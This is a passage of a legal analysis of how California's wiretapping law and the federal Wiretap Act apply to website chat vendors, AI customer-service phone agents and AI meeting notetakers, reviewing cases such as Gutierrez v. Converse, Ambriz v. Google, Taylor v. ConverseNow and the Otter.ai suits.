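Judges dismissed claims that Nationwide, Build.com and Converse had themselves eavesdropped, because a company is a party to chats with its own customers. That left claims under the aiding clause, which requires a violation by the vendor.

The plaintiffs in those three cases did not sue the vendor. The retailer had to defend software it had not written, and much of the evidence belonged to a company outside the case. In *Gutierrez*, Salesforce answered written questions as a non-party.

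The California Supreme Court's decision in *Ribas* only partly supports the aiding theory. Ribas sued the friend who had listened on the extension phone, but not the former wife who had asked her to, so the court never considered whether the wife was liable too. The wording of the clause helps plaintiffs more, since a retailer that pays a vendor plainly "employs" it. Frimpong found it enough that Nationwide had allegedly hired its vendor to intercept chats and helped it put code on the site.

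Judge Dolly Gee required more of the plaintiff in *Valenzuela v. Kroger* in March 2025. Stiehl and colleagues explain that she wanted facts showing either that the supermarket chain had itself breached a duty to visitors or that it knew its vendor, Emplifi, was doing so. Valenzuela argued that Kroger must have known Emplifi was profiting from the chats because the chatbot was quick and cheap to install and imitated Kroger's branding. She also said that Emplifi advertised sharing data with Facebook Messenger and using chats to train new chatbots. Gee dismissed the claim for good. She was not persuaded that a product's low price shows what its maker does with data, and the links and screenshots in Valenzuela's own complaint contradicted her, since Emplifi said on its website that it did not harvest data to train new chatbots.

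She contrasted this with *Rodriguez v. Ford*, in which another judge had found enough to suggest that Ford knew. Ford's vendor had advertised that it monitored billions of website visits a month and combined the data to improve its clients' marketing campaigns.

Requiring knowledge protects a retailer that didn't know what its vendor was doing, but it also gives retailers a reason not to ask. A retailer that reads its vendor's contract and finds a right to train on chats is in a worse position than one that signs without reading it. *Ford* reduces this problem somewhat, because a retailer will find it hard to deny knowing what its vendor advertises.

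### Four early rulings

The suits against Goodyear, Nationwide, Build.com and Peloton all involved a visitor, a company's chat window and an outside vendor. The judges were deciding motions to dismiss, so the results depended on what each plaintiff had alleged.

Judge Sunshine Sykes let *Byars v. Goodyear* proceed on February 3, 2023. According to Duane Morris' *Federal District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Chat Feature Wiretap Case* (2023), she found it sufficient that Byars said she had shared "personal information" in the chat. Goodyear had also tried to move the case to Ohio under its website's terms of use. Sykes held that the terms, which Byars could reach only through a privacy policy link in a pop-up banner, did not bind her.

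Eleven days later Bernal dismissed Byars's suit against Hot Topic, finding no fact suggesting that the vendor had "intercepted and used the data itself". Goodwin's *California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2023) points out that Byars had the same lawyers in both cases. Her allegation that she shared personal details had satisfied Sykes, but it seems beside the point, because the reading clause does not require a message to be personal. Sharing such details shows that her messages had contents, but not that an outsider read them.

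In August 2023, Frimpong let Valenzuela's claim against Nationwide proceed. Valenzuela had quoted the vendor, Akamai, promising "real-time insights" and data "collected as it happens", and Frimpong held that these statements made it plausible that Akamai read chats in transit. The quotations are rather weak evidence, since a company that only counts clicks could also advertise "real-time insights". Another judge had dismissed Valenzuela's suit against the coffee company Keurig, in which she made the same claim about real-time interception but did not name the vendor. Frimpong also generously inferred that Valenzuela had used Nationwide's chat window, though she had not specifically said so or said what she typed.

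Nationwide argued that Akamai had acted only for Nationwide's benefit. Frimpong considered this irrelevant because the friend in *Ribas* had also listened for someone else's benefit. In a suit against the clothing chain American Eagle, a judge of the same court had considered a similar allegation of real-time eavesdropping and concluded that the vendor acted like a tape recorder.

In her first complaint against Build.com, an online home improvement store, Silvia Garcia guessed that the chat vendor might be WhosOn or Salesforce. Judge Sabraw dismissed it in July 2023. Garcia then named Salesforce, alleging that it routed chats through its servers and that Build.com had connected its chat to Facebook. Sabraw dismissed the case again in *Garcia v. Build.com, Inc* (Southern District of California, 2024), with permission to amend, because Garcia had not explained how she knew any of this. It was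 fair to require an explanation, since a technically skilled person can often see where a browser sends messages, and Gutierrez's expert identified Salesforce's addresses in the Converse case.

Sabraw's alternative reason is less convincing. He adopted the capability test but held that routing chats through Salesforce's servers suggested only that Salesforce stored them for its client. Salesforce could have stored the chats for its client and still have been able to use them for itself. Sabraw admitted that his conclusion was in tension with his ruling on similar allegations the month before.

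State judges could be more lenient toward plaintiffs. In August 2023, a Los Angeles judge let every claim against the underwear company Jockey proceed and said the plaintiff did not need to give specific details about the vendor, according to Stiehl, Canter and Ferver (2023), in *Chatbot Lawsuits Push Calif. Courts To Rethink Wiretap Law*. Those claims included one under section 632.7, which covers calls between telephones. Frimpong, Bernal and Sabraw had all rejected such claims over chats typed on a smartphone because there was no telephone at the other end.

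In *Jones v. Peloton*, Judge James Lorenz dismissed Julie Jones's first complaint in March 2024 but let her amended one proceed in July. The amended complaint survived because it alleged that Drift, Peloton's chat vendor, used chats to improve its own software, including the machine learning behind its chatbots, and so increased its own value. Peloton had argued that a vendor becomes an eavesdropper only if it combines, passes on or sells the data. It added that Jones seemed to have used a simple rule-based chatbot, not Drift's AI. Jones answered that Drift learned from all chats, whichever kind of chatbot handled them.

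Lorenz held that Drift was a third party because it allegedly used the chats for its own benefit and not solely for Peloton's. That allegation should satisfy even the stricter extension test. The standard is also easy to meet, because a vendor benefits whenever it learns anything reusable from a chat, even if the improved software also helps its clients. FBT Gibbons' *ChatBot or Not*, from the law firm that represented Build.com, concludes that many of these suits depend on how specifically the plaintiff can show that the vendor benefits from the data.

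### Gutierrez v. Converse

Gutierrez's case went further than these because both sides had gathered evidence by the time Kato ruled in July 2024. Converse's expert testified that messages were encrypted in transit. He added that the internet splits messages into packets, which makes it "virtually impossible" to learn their contents before the destination computer receives them. He said Salesforce might see transcripts only if Converse asked it for technical help and gave it access.

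Gutierrez relied partly on a spreadsheet of logins to Converse's version of Service Cloud, which included five accounts with names such as "Insights Integration" and "Chatter Expert – Salesforce.com". She had no evidence of who these users were, or that any of them had read a chat as it happened. Her lawyer said he had used Chrome's developer tools to watch messages go to Salesforce unencrypted. He conceded that he had no training in technology, and Kato held that he was not competent to testify about what he saw.

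Gutierrez's best argument was that Salesforce, whose computers ran Converse's chat software, decrypted each message when it arrived, attached an identifier and encrypted it again for the agent. Encryption protects a message from outsiders along the route, but the message must be decrypted before an agent can read it. The argument was plausible, but her expert had found only what looked like an identifier. Even proof of the whole process might not have been enough, since it is not obvious that software reads a message when it mechanically adds a number to it.

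Kato ruled for Converse. She treated the destination as Converse's own application, so a connection to a Salesforce address did not show that Salesforce had received anything for itself. The testimony about packets is harder to accept as a general answer because it would seem to mean that nobody could ever read an internet message in transit, an objection raised in *Torres*.

The Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling in July 2025 because the evidence showed only that Salesforce could have read the chats. Without a violation by Salesforce, Converse could not be liable for aiding one. Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl later ruled for the clothing retailer Beyond Yoga on similar grounds, as Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026) reports.

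Gutierrez also sued under the tapping clause, which would have suited her better because it does not require that anyone read the messages. The majority found no evidence of the connection that clause requires and left open whether the clause can cover internet messages, as Blank Rome's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Converse's Win in CIPA Chat Case* notes.

In his concurrence, Bybee rejected the idea that CIPA's tapping clause covers internet use on a smartphone, because a telephone in 1967 had a wire and one use, while a smartphone is a small computer that also makes calls. The legislature had repeatedly updated CIPA for cellular and cordless phones, and in 2017 it added a section that mentions websites and social media, but it never extended the tapping clause to the internet. Two state trial judges had taken the opposite view because the clause does not distinguish between a telephone's functions.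 The text gives their reading some support, since the clause covers any telephone "instrument" and an iPhone is arguably one. But the words beside it, "wire, line, cable", describe a telephone network, and federal judges have overwhelmingly agreed with Bybee.

Bybee also thought that the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's modern privacy statute, probably covered Gutierrez's complaint. This is doubtful because the provision he cited lets people sue when a company's poor security exposes their data, which fits a hack much better than a retailer's deliberate choice of a chat vendor.

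## 2023 to 2026: AI that answers or analyses customer calls

California's legislature wrote CIPA with telephone calls in mind, so people who sue over customer service lines can avoid much of the argument about whether the law covers the internet. But they face a different problem because companies sell two kinds of AI for these lines. A law against eavesdropping fits AI that listens while someone else talks to the caller much better than it fits AI that talks to the caller itself.

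### Software that talks and software that listens

ConverseNow's assistant, which took Eliza Taylor's pizza order, talks to callers. Other products listen silently while a human employee handles the call, and may transcribe the conversation, estimate the caller's mood or show the employee suggested replies.

Listening software does what Joan Clark did in *Ribas*, when she listened on an extension phone while two other people talked. Its vendor can hardly claim to be taking part in the call, so the vendor usually argues that it is only the deployer's tool. The vendor of a talking agent can also argue that it is taking part, because the caller is speaking to its software and often to nobody else.

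Google's Cloud Contact Center AI allegedly both answers customer calls and analyzes them, sometimes in the same call. A "virtual agent" speaks with the caller first, and if the call passes to a human employee, the software keeps recording and analyzing it, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) notes that the employee also gets a transcript of the caller's conversation with the virtual agent. In principle, Google could be a participant in the call until the employee takes over and an eavesdropper after that.

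### Ambriz v. Google and the telephone-company exemption

Misael Ambriz, who lives in Napa County, called Verizon's customer service line several times. He sued Google on October 23, 2023. His *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accused Google of recording his conversations and learning their contents without his consent, and it relied only on section 631.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on June 20, 2024, without choosing between the extension test and the capability test. Her order in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) relied on section 631(b), which seldom matters in website cases. That section exempts public utilities and telephone companies that provide communications services, along with their "officers, employees or agents", but only when they act to build, maintain or operate the company's services and facilities.

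Ambriz's lawyer conceded that Verizon was a telephone company. Lin then found that Google was Verizon's agent, which in California law means someone who represents another in dealings with outsiders. Ambriz's own allegation that callers reasonably believed the virtual agent came from Verizon helped to show that Google was representing Verizon. Verizon had also hired Google to listen to the calls that Google did not answer, and had decided which features it wanted. Lin held that helping Verizon's staff answer customers served the operation of Verizon's services.

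Ambriz argued that the exemption covered only wiretapping that a telephone company needs to do. Lin answered that the statute requires a purpose and does not mention necessity. Her reading follows the wording closely, but it exempts a wide range of what telephone companies do. It covers a technician who listens to a line to find a fault, which is clearly part of operating the network, and also software that suggests replies to a billing question, which helps with something any business does. The exemption is still a narrow defense for AI vendors in general, because businesses such as pizza chains and banks are not telephone companies.

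Lin thought it "doubtful" that Ambriz could repair his complaint, but she gave him until July 22 to try.

### How Google's defenses failed in 2025

The amended complaint avoided much of the problem by including people who had called other businesses. Top Class Actions (2025) lists Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot alongside Verizon, and Home Depot is hard to classify as a telephone company. On February 10, 2025, Lin refused to dismiss the case. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes the four defenses Google raised under section 631 and her answer to each.

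Google's main defense was that it was not a third party. According to Goodwin, the company said it did not participate in the calls and had only supplied its business customers with a tool, like a tape recorder. It also said it could train its AI models on calls only with a customer's permission, and that the complaint did not allege it had done so.

Lin adopted the capability test, following Judge Breyer's reasoning in *Javier*. Google's terms of service said that Google could use data from calls for its own purposes if the business customer agreed. Google presented this condition as a limit on what it could do, but Lin considered the terms enough to support a "plausible inference" that Google was able to use the data.

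Her conclusion follows from the capability test, but it shows how harsh the test can be. Google would be a third party to Home Depot's calls even if Home Depot always refused permission. Callers cannot know what Home Depot decided, which is a good reason to let the case continue until there is evidence, but a weaker reason to ignore Home Depot's refusal once the evidence is in. Under the extension test, the same term would have helped Google unless the plaintiffs could allege that a customer had given permission.

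Google also argued that the complaint accused its software, and that software is not a "person" who can violate the statute. Lin quickly rejected this argument because a corporation is a person in law and Google had acted through its technology. Accepting the argument would let a company avoid CIPA by automating its eavesdropping.

The third defense was that nobody had alleged that the calls were read in transit. Lin pointed to allegations that the software transcribes calls, works out what callers want and guides employees, all in real time. Vendors of such software will find it hard to use the defense that worked for ActiveProspect in *Torres*, where the software stored what people typed and nobody read it until later. A suggested reply is useless after the caller has hung up, so the software has to interpret the words during the call, and the vendor will usually advertise that it does.

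The tapping clause refers to a telephone "wire, line, cable, or instrument", and Google's last defense was that the complaint did not make clear how the plaintiffs had placed their calls. Lin held that a smartphone is a telephone instrument, at least when someone uses it to make a call. Her holding is compatible with Judge Bybee's later concurrence in *Gutierrez*, which objected to applying the clause to a phone's internet functions.

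Ambriz also brought a new claim over his calls to Verizon under section 637.5, which concerns satellite and cable television companies. The section prohibits anyone who receives subscriber information from such a company from recording conversations inside a subscriber's home without consent. Lin let the claim proceed because other courts had treated Verizon as such a company, customers generally have to identify their accounts when they call for help, and Ambriz said he had called from home. The telephone-company exemption limits only section 631, so it does not bar this claim.

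The case is now about consent. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google moved to dismiss a third amended complaint, which involves calls to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. Google said these businesses had told callers that they use outside service providers to record and assist with calls, and that Google "strictly requires" all its customers to make such disclosures. In September Google filed its reply, normally the last brief before a judge rules on a motion. In it, Google said the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions", according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

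This defense could succeed where the earlier ones failed, because it does not depend on what Google can do with the data. Its strength will depend on where the disclosures appeared. A caller who hears a disclosure at the start of a call can hang up, but many callers will never have seen one that appears only in a website's privacy policy.

### Taylor v. ConverseNow, step by step

In *Taylor*, Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to apply the same law to software that talks. The complaint alleges that ConverseNow's assistant gives a name and says it works at the store. According to the company's website, human workers may listen in to finish complex orders and to teach the software to handle similar ones.

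Illston first considered whether ConverseNow was a third party. She noted that some judges ask only whether the vendor is a separate company from the deployer, and she found this approach less helpful. It would be simple to apply, but almost every vendor would count as a third party. She chose the capability test and quoted ConverseNow's privacy policy, which said that the company uses information to improve its "ordering platform, advertisements, products, and services". ConverseNow also advertised that its system learns from the millions of calls it handles.

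These statements describe actual use, so Taylor should also have met the extension test. Illston contrasted the case with *Graham* on this point. Her choice of test therefore probably did not affect the result. She also specified that capability is enough only to make a vendor a third party under the tapping and reading clauses. A plaintiff who sues under the use clause must still show that the vendor used the information.

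Illston drew support from *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services*, a 2024 case about a service that records and analyzes calls to the bank Capital One. Amazon's terms allowed it to use the content of calls to develop its AI. The judge in that case added that there was "no evidence" that the service could not use the data for another purpose. This is a strange thing to hold against a defendant before either side has produced any evidence. Amazon's terms were a much better ground for the decision. She also cited rulings against a company that made voice prints of callers and against another whose software produced data on why people had called a healthcare provider and how the calls ended. In both cases the judges thought it enough that the vendor could use what it collected to improve its product.

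ConverseNow argued that Taylor had not explained how its software worked, and so had not shown that it read her call in transit. Illston did not require a technical account. Taylor had alleged that ConverseNow redirected her call to its servers, and that its assistant answered within seconds and took her order as she spoke. Illston found that these allegations met the timing rule from *Konop*. ConverseNow had also cited several rulings in favor of chat vendors, but Illston said that pulling a chat onto a server differs from using software that "directly engages with the caller".

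Taylor might also satisfy Breyer's stricter definition in *Torres*, which requires some effort to understand a message. To take a delivery order, an assistant has to work out which pizza the caller wants and where to send it.

Taylor argued that she did not have to show intent at all. Illston disagreed, holding that a plaintiff can show that a vendor is a third party without proving that it intended to exploit the data, but must still prove that it meant to intercept the call. Taylor could easily allege that intent because ConverseNow had tailored its product to Domino's phone system.

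### Is a pizza order confidential?

Taylor also sued under section 632, which requires a confidential communication. ConverseNow argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Taylor answered that she was concerned about her name, address and credit card number.

Illston compared three earlier cases. In *Swarts v. Home Depot*, a customer asked about products and orders in an online chat, and the judge found no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. In *Smith v. YETI Coolers*, a payment company allegedly took shoppers' financial details and used them in a fraud prevention tool. In *Bales v. Sierra Trading Post*, a caller read out his card number without knowing that anyone was recording. The judges in *YETI* and *Bales* let the claims proceed, and Illston followed them because Taylor had also shared financial information. She limited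 her conclusion to the pleading stage.

The result is reasonable, but the sensitivity of the information is only indirect evidence of whether a caller expects nobody to be recording. People discuss trivial things when they firmly believe nobody is recording, and they read out card numbers on lines they know are recorded. A card number is still some evidence, because people are less willing to say one aloud when they think a stranger may be listening. Later in the case, ConverseNow could try to show that most people now expect a chain restaurant to record its calls. Taylor can respond that she expected Domino's to write down her address, not another company to keep a recording of her voice.

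### Is an AI that speaks with the caller a party?

ConverseNow argued that it was itself a party to the conversation because Domino's routed the call to ConverseNow's servers. A company whose software only listens to calls could not make this argument. Illston rejected it because callers dial Domino's and think they are talking with Domino's, when ConverseNow has redirected the call.

Under the reasoning of *Rogers*, only an outsider can listen in secret, and Taylor knew that whoever answered her call would hear her. *Ribas* concerned an "unannounced second auditor", but this call had only one listener unless a human worker joined in. Someone who answers a neighbor's phone and pretends to be the neighbor deceives the caller but does not listen in on anyone else's conversation. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quoted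 a definition of a party under the federal Wiretap Act as someone "who takes part in the conversation", which ConverseNow's software seems to fit.

The best reply is that Taylor had chosen to speak to Domino's. She dialed one of its stores, and a voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She knew that someone was listening, but not that it was ConverseNow. Like the speaker in *Ribas*, she lost control over who heard her words firsthand, even if nobody else was on the line. If someone could become a party to a call by impersonating one, a wiretapper could escape section 631 by answering other people's calls instead of tapping them.

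However, this reply may apply too broadly. Many companies hire call centers whose human workers thank callers for calling the company. Those callers are just as mistaken about whom they are speaking to, but few people would call the workers eavesdroppers. A mistaken belief therefore cannot by itself make the listener a third party.

A better distinction is whether the vendor also uses the call for its own purposes. A hired worker who takes an order and passes it on is acting for the restaurant. A company that also keeps the call to improve a product it sells to other restaurants is collecting it for itself, which the caller has no reason to expect. So the argument that a talking agent is a party still depends on the two tests. ConverseNow should share Domino's exemption if it only acted for Domino's, but it needed the caller's consent if it was also listening for its own purposes.

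Courts have not yet settled how wiretapping laws apply to AI that answers or analyses customer calls. In a decision reported on July 1, 2026, a federal judge in California granted summary judgment to Papa John's and Cognizant, a company that provides call-center services. The decision is one of the few about customer calls that a judge has made on evidence. California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) says the ruling might influence later suits under state wiretapping laws.

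Winning this argument only partly protects a vendor, because section 632 also applies to participants in a call. A ruling that ConverseNow was a party would not end Taylor's claim that it recorded her.

The complaint also quoted a contract term that forbids restaurants from suggesting that "Customer Data" is provided or endorsed by ConverseNow. The term is weak evidence of concealment, because it defines that data as what users submit to the platform and does not forbid a restaurant from telling callers that ConverseNow is answering. If the assistant had introduced itself as ConverseNow's, Taylor could not have said that she thought only Domino's was on the line.

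### Invoca and the usual recording notice

Two suits against Invoca, a San Francisco company that sells "conversation intelligence" software, do not raise the question of whether a talking agent is a party to the call, because the software only listens. In *Busby v. Invoca, Inc.*, customers of the satellite television companies DISH and DirecTV said that Invoca had recorded and analyzed their calls. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case on March 14, 2025. He noted that Invoca was a separate company, had taken no part in the conversations, and claimed a right to use data from the calls to "market" and "enhance" its own services.

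DISH had told the customers that it monitored and recorded calls "for quality assurance or training purposes", and DirecTV had given a similar warning. Donato held that the customers had not consented through these notices to Invoca recording the calls in the way they alleged. He also held that the customers plausibly expected the conversation to stay between them and the television company.

That ruling is bad for businesses that rely on the standard announcement. It is fair when applied to analysis by an outside company, because "quality assurance" suggests a supervisor checking on staff. It is harder to accept for the recording itself, because someone told that a company records its calls can hardly be surprised that a recording exists, and businesses often rent their recording equipment. Google's disclosures in *Ambriz*, if callers received them, go further than those in *Busby* because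 they mention outside service providers.

Donato also let a Pennsylvania resident sue under both CIPA and Pennsylvania law. Invoca has its headquarters in San Francisco, and he found it plausible that the recording and analysis took place in California. A vendor based in California may therefore face CIPA claims from callers anywhere in the country.

Martin Valencia and Melanie Thomas, both AT&T subscribers, sued Invoca in Los Angeles in February 2025, alleging that its software transcribed their calls to AT&T and analyzed details such as the reason for each call and its outcome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Invoca Accused of Recording AT&T Client Calls Without Consent* (2025). On November 17, Judge Hernán Vera of the Central District of California let the suit proceed, finding it sufficiently alleged that Invoca was a third party rather than merely AT&T's agent, as Bloomberg Law's *AT&T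 Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025) reports. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, explain that Vera adopted the capability test but also found that the plaintiffs had alleged actual use. The plaintiffs said that Invoca's software searched calls for particular phrases and detected callers' feelings, then gave its client the results in dashboards and searchable transcripts.

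AT&T and Verizon are both telephone companies, so *Valencia* is hard to reconcile with the first ruling in *Ambriz* by looking only at the deployers. The difference may lie in what the plaintiffs alleged about the vendors. Ambriz's first complaint described Google doing what Verizon had hired it to do, and Lin took that as proof that Google was Verizon's agent. The AT&T subscribers alleged that Invoca also used calls for its own purposes. An agent can have its own interests, but improving a product that Invoca sells to other companies is not obviously part of operating AT&T's services. A plaintiff who can allege such use has an answer to both the telephone-company exemption and the extension test.

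### Lisota v. Heartland Dental and the federal exception

Megan Lisota's case shows how differently the federal Wiretap Act can treat similar software. She was a patient of Tru Family Dental, a dental chain, and called one of its clinics several times over two years to make appointments. Heartland Dental, which handles administrative work for dental clinics, had moved their phones to a system run by RingCentral. Its software transcribed calls as they happened, summarized them and analyzed callers' tone of voice. Heartland used it to find callers who had not booked an appointment, and an executive said staff typically called them back within ten minutes.

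In July 2025 Lisota sued both companies under only the federal Act. Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case on January 13, 2026, although she found that Lisota had standing. Lisota's injury did not resemble the traditional wrong of publicizing someone's private life, because RingCentral had only passed information between parties to the calls and used it internally. But secret listening closely resembles another traditional wrong, intruding on someone's private affairs, and Jenkins considered wiretapping a typical example of it.

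Lisota lost because of the ordinary-course exception. She accepted that RingCentral was a communications provider and asked Jenkins to follow Judge Koh's narrow reading of it in the Gmail cases, which requires a link between the interception and the service. Jenkins held that RingCentral would win even on that reading. Lisota argued nobody needs AI to make or receive a call. Jenkins answered that RingCentral sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", not a plain telephone service, and that it could not supply live transcripts without listening to calls live.

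She treated the training of RingCentral's software as at least "incidental" to the service because it helped maintain and improve that service. She found this connection much closer than the one Google had claimed in *Matera* between Gmail and advertising, since training changes the service itself, while advertising is only one possible source of funding.

This distinction between advertising and training is sound, but letting the provider define its own service is more doubtful. If analysis is necessary because the provider advertises analysis, a company can widen the exception by rewriting its sales material. On the narrow reading, profiting from a practice does not make it ordinary, and advertising it should not count for much more. Jenkins could reply that the product included these features and Heartland used them, whereas targeted advertising was not a feature that Gmail users used.

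Lisota raised the problem when she amended her complaint and the defendants again asked Jenkins to dismiss it. In *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*, Busch quotes Jenkins acknowledging Lisota's argument that the defendants wanted "to destroy any limiting principle". Jenkins still dismissed the case for good on July 24, 2026. Becker's reports that she did not allow another attempt because Lisota had already had a chance to amend.

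The January order leaves some limits on the exception. Lisota had argued in her brief that RingCentral used calls to refine algorithms in distinct products for other customers, but Jenkins found that the complaint did not plausibly allege that RingCentral processed calls for reasons separate from its communication service. A provider that used dental calls to train an unrelated product would have a weaker case. The exception also covers only providers of communication services. RingCentral carries the calls it analyzes, but a company that only analyzes calls carried by someone else would first have to show that it is a provider.

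### Why both rulings can be right

In *Taylor*, the judge considered whether the vendor was a third party, and its use of calls to improve its software helped to make it one. In *Lisota*, the judge considered whether the same kind of use fell within the vendor's ordinary business, and found that it did. The two rulings don't contradict each other because they address different questions.

Section 631 of CIPA has no general exception for a provider's ordinary business. Its nearest equivalent is the exemption for telephone companies, utilities and their agents, which ConverseNow did not invoke. Illston therefore had to ask whether ConverseNow was an outsider to the call, and a company that uses the call for its own purposes looks like one. Under the federal Act, Jenkins could stop before reaching that question, because there is no interception if a provider's equipment is not a "device".

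The two laws also differ on consent. Federal law generally requires only one party's consent, so Lisota might have lost even without the ordinary-course exception. But her complaint left it unclear whether the clinic's staff or Heartland had answered her calls, and she argued that Heartland was not a party and could not consent.

If a patient in California calls a clinic that uses RingCentral and nobody mentions the software, the patient has no federal claim on Jenkins's reasoning. Under CIPA, the patient can argue that RingCentral is a third party on either test, because it uses the calls to improve its own products. RingCentral might respond that it is exempt as a telephone company. Lisota's complaint compared it to "a traditional telephone provider", and Lin held that the exemption does not require necessity. But Ambriz conceded that Verizon was a telephone company, so Lin did not have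 to decide which newer kinds of phone service qualify. ConverseNow would find this argument much harder to make for a restaurant's calls.

Farley and Saladrigas expect future suits to cluster in places where plaintiffs can also use a state wiretapping law like CIPA. Illinois itself generally requires everyone's consent to a recording, but Lisota did not bring a claim under that state's law.

### Thompson v. SoundHound AI

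The next lawsuit over a restaurant's phone agent included no federal claims. In late July 2026, a California woman named Thompson sued SoundHound AI in Alameda County Superior Court, a state court. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, describe her account of SoundHound's "Smart Ordering" product. She says that when someone dials a restaurant's published number, the call goes to SoundHound's servers before any human greeting plays, and SoundHound answers and transcribes it.

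Thompson, who had called a Chipotle, alleged that SoundHound collected her name and credit card information, kept the information to improve its AI models, and shared call data with outside contractors, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). Bleicher and Landis suggest that she sued only under state law to keep the case in state court, where the rules on standing can be less strict. *Popa v. Microsoft* has made that choice attractive to plaintiffs, although a caller who read out a card number has a better argument for standing than Popa, who browsed a pet shop's website.

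Besides sections 631 and 632, Thompson relies on section 632.7, which covers cellular and cordless calls. Under this section, she does not have to prove that her order was confidential. SoundHound also cannot defeat this claim by arguing that its agent was a party to the call, because the section has applied to participants as well as outsiders since *Smith v. LoanMe*.

SoundHound could also argue that a server running an AI agent is not a telephone. Section 632.7 requires a listed type of device at each end of the communication, and judges have refused to apply it to website chats because there was no telephone at the business's end. The argument seems weaker here because Thompson dialed an ordinary phone number and had a spoken conversation.

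The notice may cause Thompson more trouble. She heard that the call "will be recorded", and people who keep talking after such a warning have generally consented to being recorded. She replies that the notice did not say an outside AI company would receive the call and use it for itself. That is a good answer under the reading clause, which concerns who learns what was said. It is less convincing under section 632.7, because *LoanMe* read "consent" in that section as consent to the recording. *Busby* supports her on section 632, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind a state court.

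Thompson also cites SoundHound's own privacy policy, as Taylor did with ConverseNow's. The policy says that SoundHound uses conversations to improve its services and shares some information with partners, which Thompson uses to argue that SoundHound was acting for itself and not merely as an extension of Chipotle. Few callers would ever see such a policy, so it can do little to prove their consent, but it can give them strong evidence of what the vendor does with their calls. A vendor could remove these statements, but if it kept using the calls, it would be hiding a practice that its own files might later reveal. As of October 22, 2026, Bleicher and Landis reported no ruling on Thompson's claims.

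## 2025 to 2026: AI notetakers in meetings and medical visits

A restaurant that installs an AI phone agent makes that choice for all its callers. In an online meeting, one of the participants usually deploys the AI notetaker, and may have connected it to a calendar months earlier and forgotten about it. The other participants have no dealings with the vendor and may not know the notetaker is there.

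### A bot that joins the call

Otter.ai, a company in Mountain View, California, reported over 25 million users in 2025. Its Otter Notetaker joins Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams calls as an extra participant and sends the meeting audio to Otter in real time. According to the first complaint against the company, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the bot asks the meeting's host to let it in if the host has no Otter account, but may join without asking anyone if the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting platform. It never asks the other participants for permission. Otter can email them a notice before the meeting, but only if the account holder has switched that setting on.

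The others therefore learn about the bot mainly by noticing it in the attendee list. According to the complaint, only the host can turn it off during the meeting. Otter could have given others that control too, as its competitor Read.ai lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording, even people without an account.

The audio and transcript go to Otter's servers. Otter keeps personal information for "as long as necessary" for its stated purposes. One of those purposes is training Otter's AI, which has no natural end date, and ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out that readers have to find this purpose in a separate passage. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), the bot joins even meetings that the user has declined, and emails notes to attendees in a way that prompts them to connect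 their own accounts. If an employer later revokes the bot's access, Otter still has what the bot captured.

People also forget that a bot is there. In February 2025, a company dismissed one of its scientists, Lindsay Waninger, in an online meeting, and a Fireflies.ai notetaker kept transcribing after she left. It then sent her the transcript, in which a participant hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man", according to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026). Waninger sued for discrimination rather than wiretapping.

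### Software that listens on one person's computer

Granola makes a notetaker that works without sending a bot to join the meeting. PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* summarizes the description of the program in the complaint against the company. The program captures the user's voice from the microphone and everyone else's from the computer's audio output, so it works with almost any calling app. It sends the audio to a transcription company working for Granola, which transcribes it in real time. The user can share the notes through a link, and anyone with the link can read them and ask a chatbot what the participants discussed.

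Granola advertises that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." A user can set it to post a message in the meeting's chat or put a mark on their own video, but both options are off by default. The other participants can't control the program, and unless the user tells them about it, they won't know to object or leave.

Granola states that it does not save the audio, so it could argue under section 632 that turning speech into text is not recording. The argument isn't very strong, because a full transcript serves most of the same purposes as a recording and the section also covers eavesdropping. Discarding the audio helps even less under the reading clause of section 631. O'Connell observes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that this clause concerns learning what people said, which a company can do without storing any sound.

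Granola could also argue that it captures the sound after the call has reached the user's computer, when the call is no longer "in transit." The court in *Rogers* accepted a similar argument, but the clause also covers messages being received in California, and Granola's software transcribes the words as they arrive.

### The suits against Otter

Justin Brewer of San Jacinto, California, had no Otter account, but on February 24, 2025, he joined a Zoom meeting in which another participant was using Otter. He sued Otter on August 15 in the Northern District of California, seeking to represent everyone in the same position. By the end of September Otter faced four such suits, which the court combined as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

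Brewer alleged that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, "as opposed to the Otter accountholder", would obtain and keep what he said or train its software on it. He did not allege that he had failed to notice a notetaker. His lawyers probably chose this wording deliberately. Someone who sees a bot called Otter Notetaker among the attendees and keeps talking has arguably agreed to let a colleague take notes, but it is much harder to argue that he has agreed to give a software company training data. Judge Donato had made a similar distinction in *Busby*, where callers knew that a television company was recording them but not that another company would analyze the calls.

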